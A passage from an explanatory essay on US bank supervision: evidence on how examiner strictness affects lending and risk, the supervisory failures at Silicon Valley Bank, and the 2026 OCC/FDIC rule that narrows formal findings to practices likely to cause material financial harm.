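The unsupervised thrifts also grew much faster than the others. Supervision had evidently been holding back growth, but much of that growth was in loans that later cost taxpayers money, so slower growth under supervision is not always bad.

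### Effects on lending and new products

Other research has found drawbacks. Hirtle and colleagues cite six studies of how tough examiners are, and most found that tougher standards went with slower loan growth or stricter conditions for borrowers. It is hard to tell how many of the loans that banks didn't make would have been good ones. Examiners also tend to become tougher in recessions, when fewer firms want to borrow anyway.

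The studies they cite on how often examiners visit and how far they travel are more favourable to supervision. One found higher profits and smaller loan losses at banks that examiners were legally required to visit more often. Two others found that banks took more risk and earned less after a nearby supervisory office closed. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that examiners may strengthen a bank's own risk managers and pass on good practice from other banks. This would help explain how supervision can reduce risk without reducing profit, though Danielsson worries about spreading the same practices everywhere.

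Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, studied 91 US bank holding companies before and after a 2018 law relaxed some rules. The large banks that benefited took more risk, but they also became more profitable and spent less on compliance. This is only indirect evidence about supervision, because the law changed rules rather than the work of examiners. The data end in early 2020, and some of the higher profit may have been a reward for risks that had not yet caused losses.

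None of these studies measures innovation. A bank could keep its profits and total lending steady while offering fewer new products or refusing unusual borrowers, and its customers would then bear most of the loss. Even so, the studies offer good evidence that supervision reduces risk, but much less that it does great harm to society. Danielsson and Uthemann's warning could still prove right, because it concerned far more intrusive monitoring than examiners carry out today.

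### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 depositors took out $40 billion in one day, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next day, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. California's regulator closed the bank on that second day.

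Supervisors had noticed problems at Silicon Valley Bank. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in July 2026 that dozens of findings were still open when the bank failed. Yet its overall rating was a favourable 2. In April 2023 a Fed review led by Bowman's predecessor, Michael Barr, concluded that supervisors "did not fully appreciate" how vulnerable the bank was and acted too slowly, as Banking Exchange's *Fed Lists Supervisory Failings in SVB Collapse* reports. The review also blamed recent policy changes that had weakened standards and made supervisors less assertive.

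Bowman draws a different lesson, which is that "more findings do not equal better supervision". As in a security centre with too many alerts, a long list of minor findings could have distracted both the bank and its examiners from the serious ones. This is plausible, but the number of findings was itself a warning. The Fed's review counted 31, about three times the average at similar banks. (Such counts can include problems that a bank has already fixed. Campbell (2026), in *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*, reports that Fed staff took several months to update their records after banks had resolved an issue.)

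Supervisors had raised alerts at this bank but did not respond forcefully enough. A higher threshold for findings would help if it made the serious ones stand out, but it would not by itself make anyone act on them sooner.

The dispute about what went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank continues. In March 2026 the Fed hired an outside firm to study the failure again (ABA Banking Journal, 2026, *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure*). The Fed describes its first review as rushed and limited in scope. In September Bowman said early results supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), critics in Congress say the firm has a conflict of interest. The American Prospect (2026) accuses Bowman of trying to rewrite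 history and points out that two earlier reviews reached broadly similar conclusions.

### A higher threshold for findings

In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed to limit formal findings mainly to practices that threaten material financial harm. They issued the final rule in August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November. It creates three levels of criticism.

| Level | When examiners may use it | What the bank must do |
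|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | Imprudent conduct that is likely to do material financial harm or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk, or that has already done such harm to the bank | Comply with any formal order that follows |
| Matter requiring attention | Imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to have these effects in foreseeable conditions, or that has already harmed the bank; or a violation of banking law | Fix the problem and report to its board |
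| Supervisory observation | A lesser weakness | Nothing |

The rule binds the OCC and FDIC, and a future administration would normally need a new public consultation to undo it. The Fed has adopted a similar standard only as guidance, which is easier to reverse. The Fed reserves findings for a "significant probability of significant harm", according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). State supervisors have not changed their approach, so a state examiner may issue a formal finding where a federal one would only make an observation.

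Supporters say that examiners have spent too much time on trivia. Bowman's examples include gaps in documents and poor attendance at committee meetings, according to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026). With fewer such findings, banks could spend more time on serious risks and might drop fewer harmless projects for fear of an objection. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision* predicts lower costs and more consistent treatment of banks, but warns that much depends on how the agencies apply the rule.

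Opponents reply that by the time harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it. Some commenters on the proposal argued that poor procedures are an early sign of financial trouble, but the agencies answered that this did not match their experience. The agencies also said that examiners could have issued an MRA to Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 under the new standard, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable. But they wrote this after rates had risen, and the old standard had also allowed examiners to act.

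The agencies considered whether "likely" should mean a particular probability, such as 10 or 51 per cent, and decided not to set one. Under the general cost rule, a threshold of 51 per cent makes sense only if a missed threat is about as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 10 per cent only if a missed threat is nine times as bad. Suppose a practice has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $2 billion loss. The expected loss is $100 million, five times the $20 million cost of an objection in the earlier example, but few people would call the loss likely. Examiners could still issue an MRA if the loss was reasonably foreseeable. They could also use the separate test for risk to the insurance fund, which is meant for weaknesses such as a poor plan for emergency funding.

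Danielsson's critique supports the part of the rule that leaves banks more room to differ. The agencies confirmed that examiners can't call a bank imprudent merely because it does not follow the best practice of its peers. But the critique counts against the rule's definition of financial harm, which is based on effects on capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Supervisors already know how to measure most of these, and the agencies treat the stability of the whole system as a separate matter.

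The OCC's estimate of savings can be roughly compared with the damage from bank failures. If one extra failure did $10 billion of damage, savings of $100 million a year would cover one such failure every 100 years. The estimate leaves out any useful lending that banks resume. The OCC concedes that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks and, in extreme cases, lead to a failure, but it considers delays unlikely.

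How examiners respond may matter as much as the wording. Another letter to Bowman, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites a Wall Street Journal report that supervisors took some examiners off their jobs after banks complained about them. Some examiners reportedly concluded that they should avoid being tough. If so, the model of dropped projects applies to them too, because an examiner who fears for their career may drop a justified finding without leaving any record of it.

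A further change may provide better evidence. In October 2026 the Fed announced that it would reorganise supervision into five regions (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Some banks that were among the largest in one of the 12 districts will share a new region with bigger banks. If examiners give them less attention as a result, researchers could test whether the same banks then take more risk.
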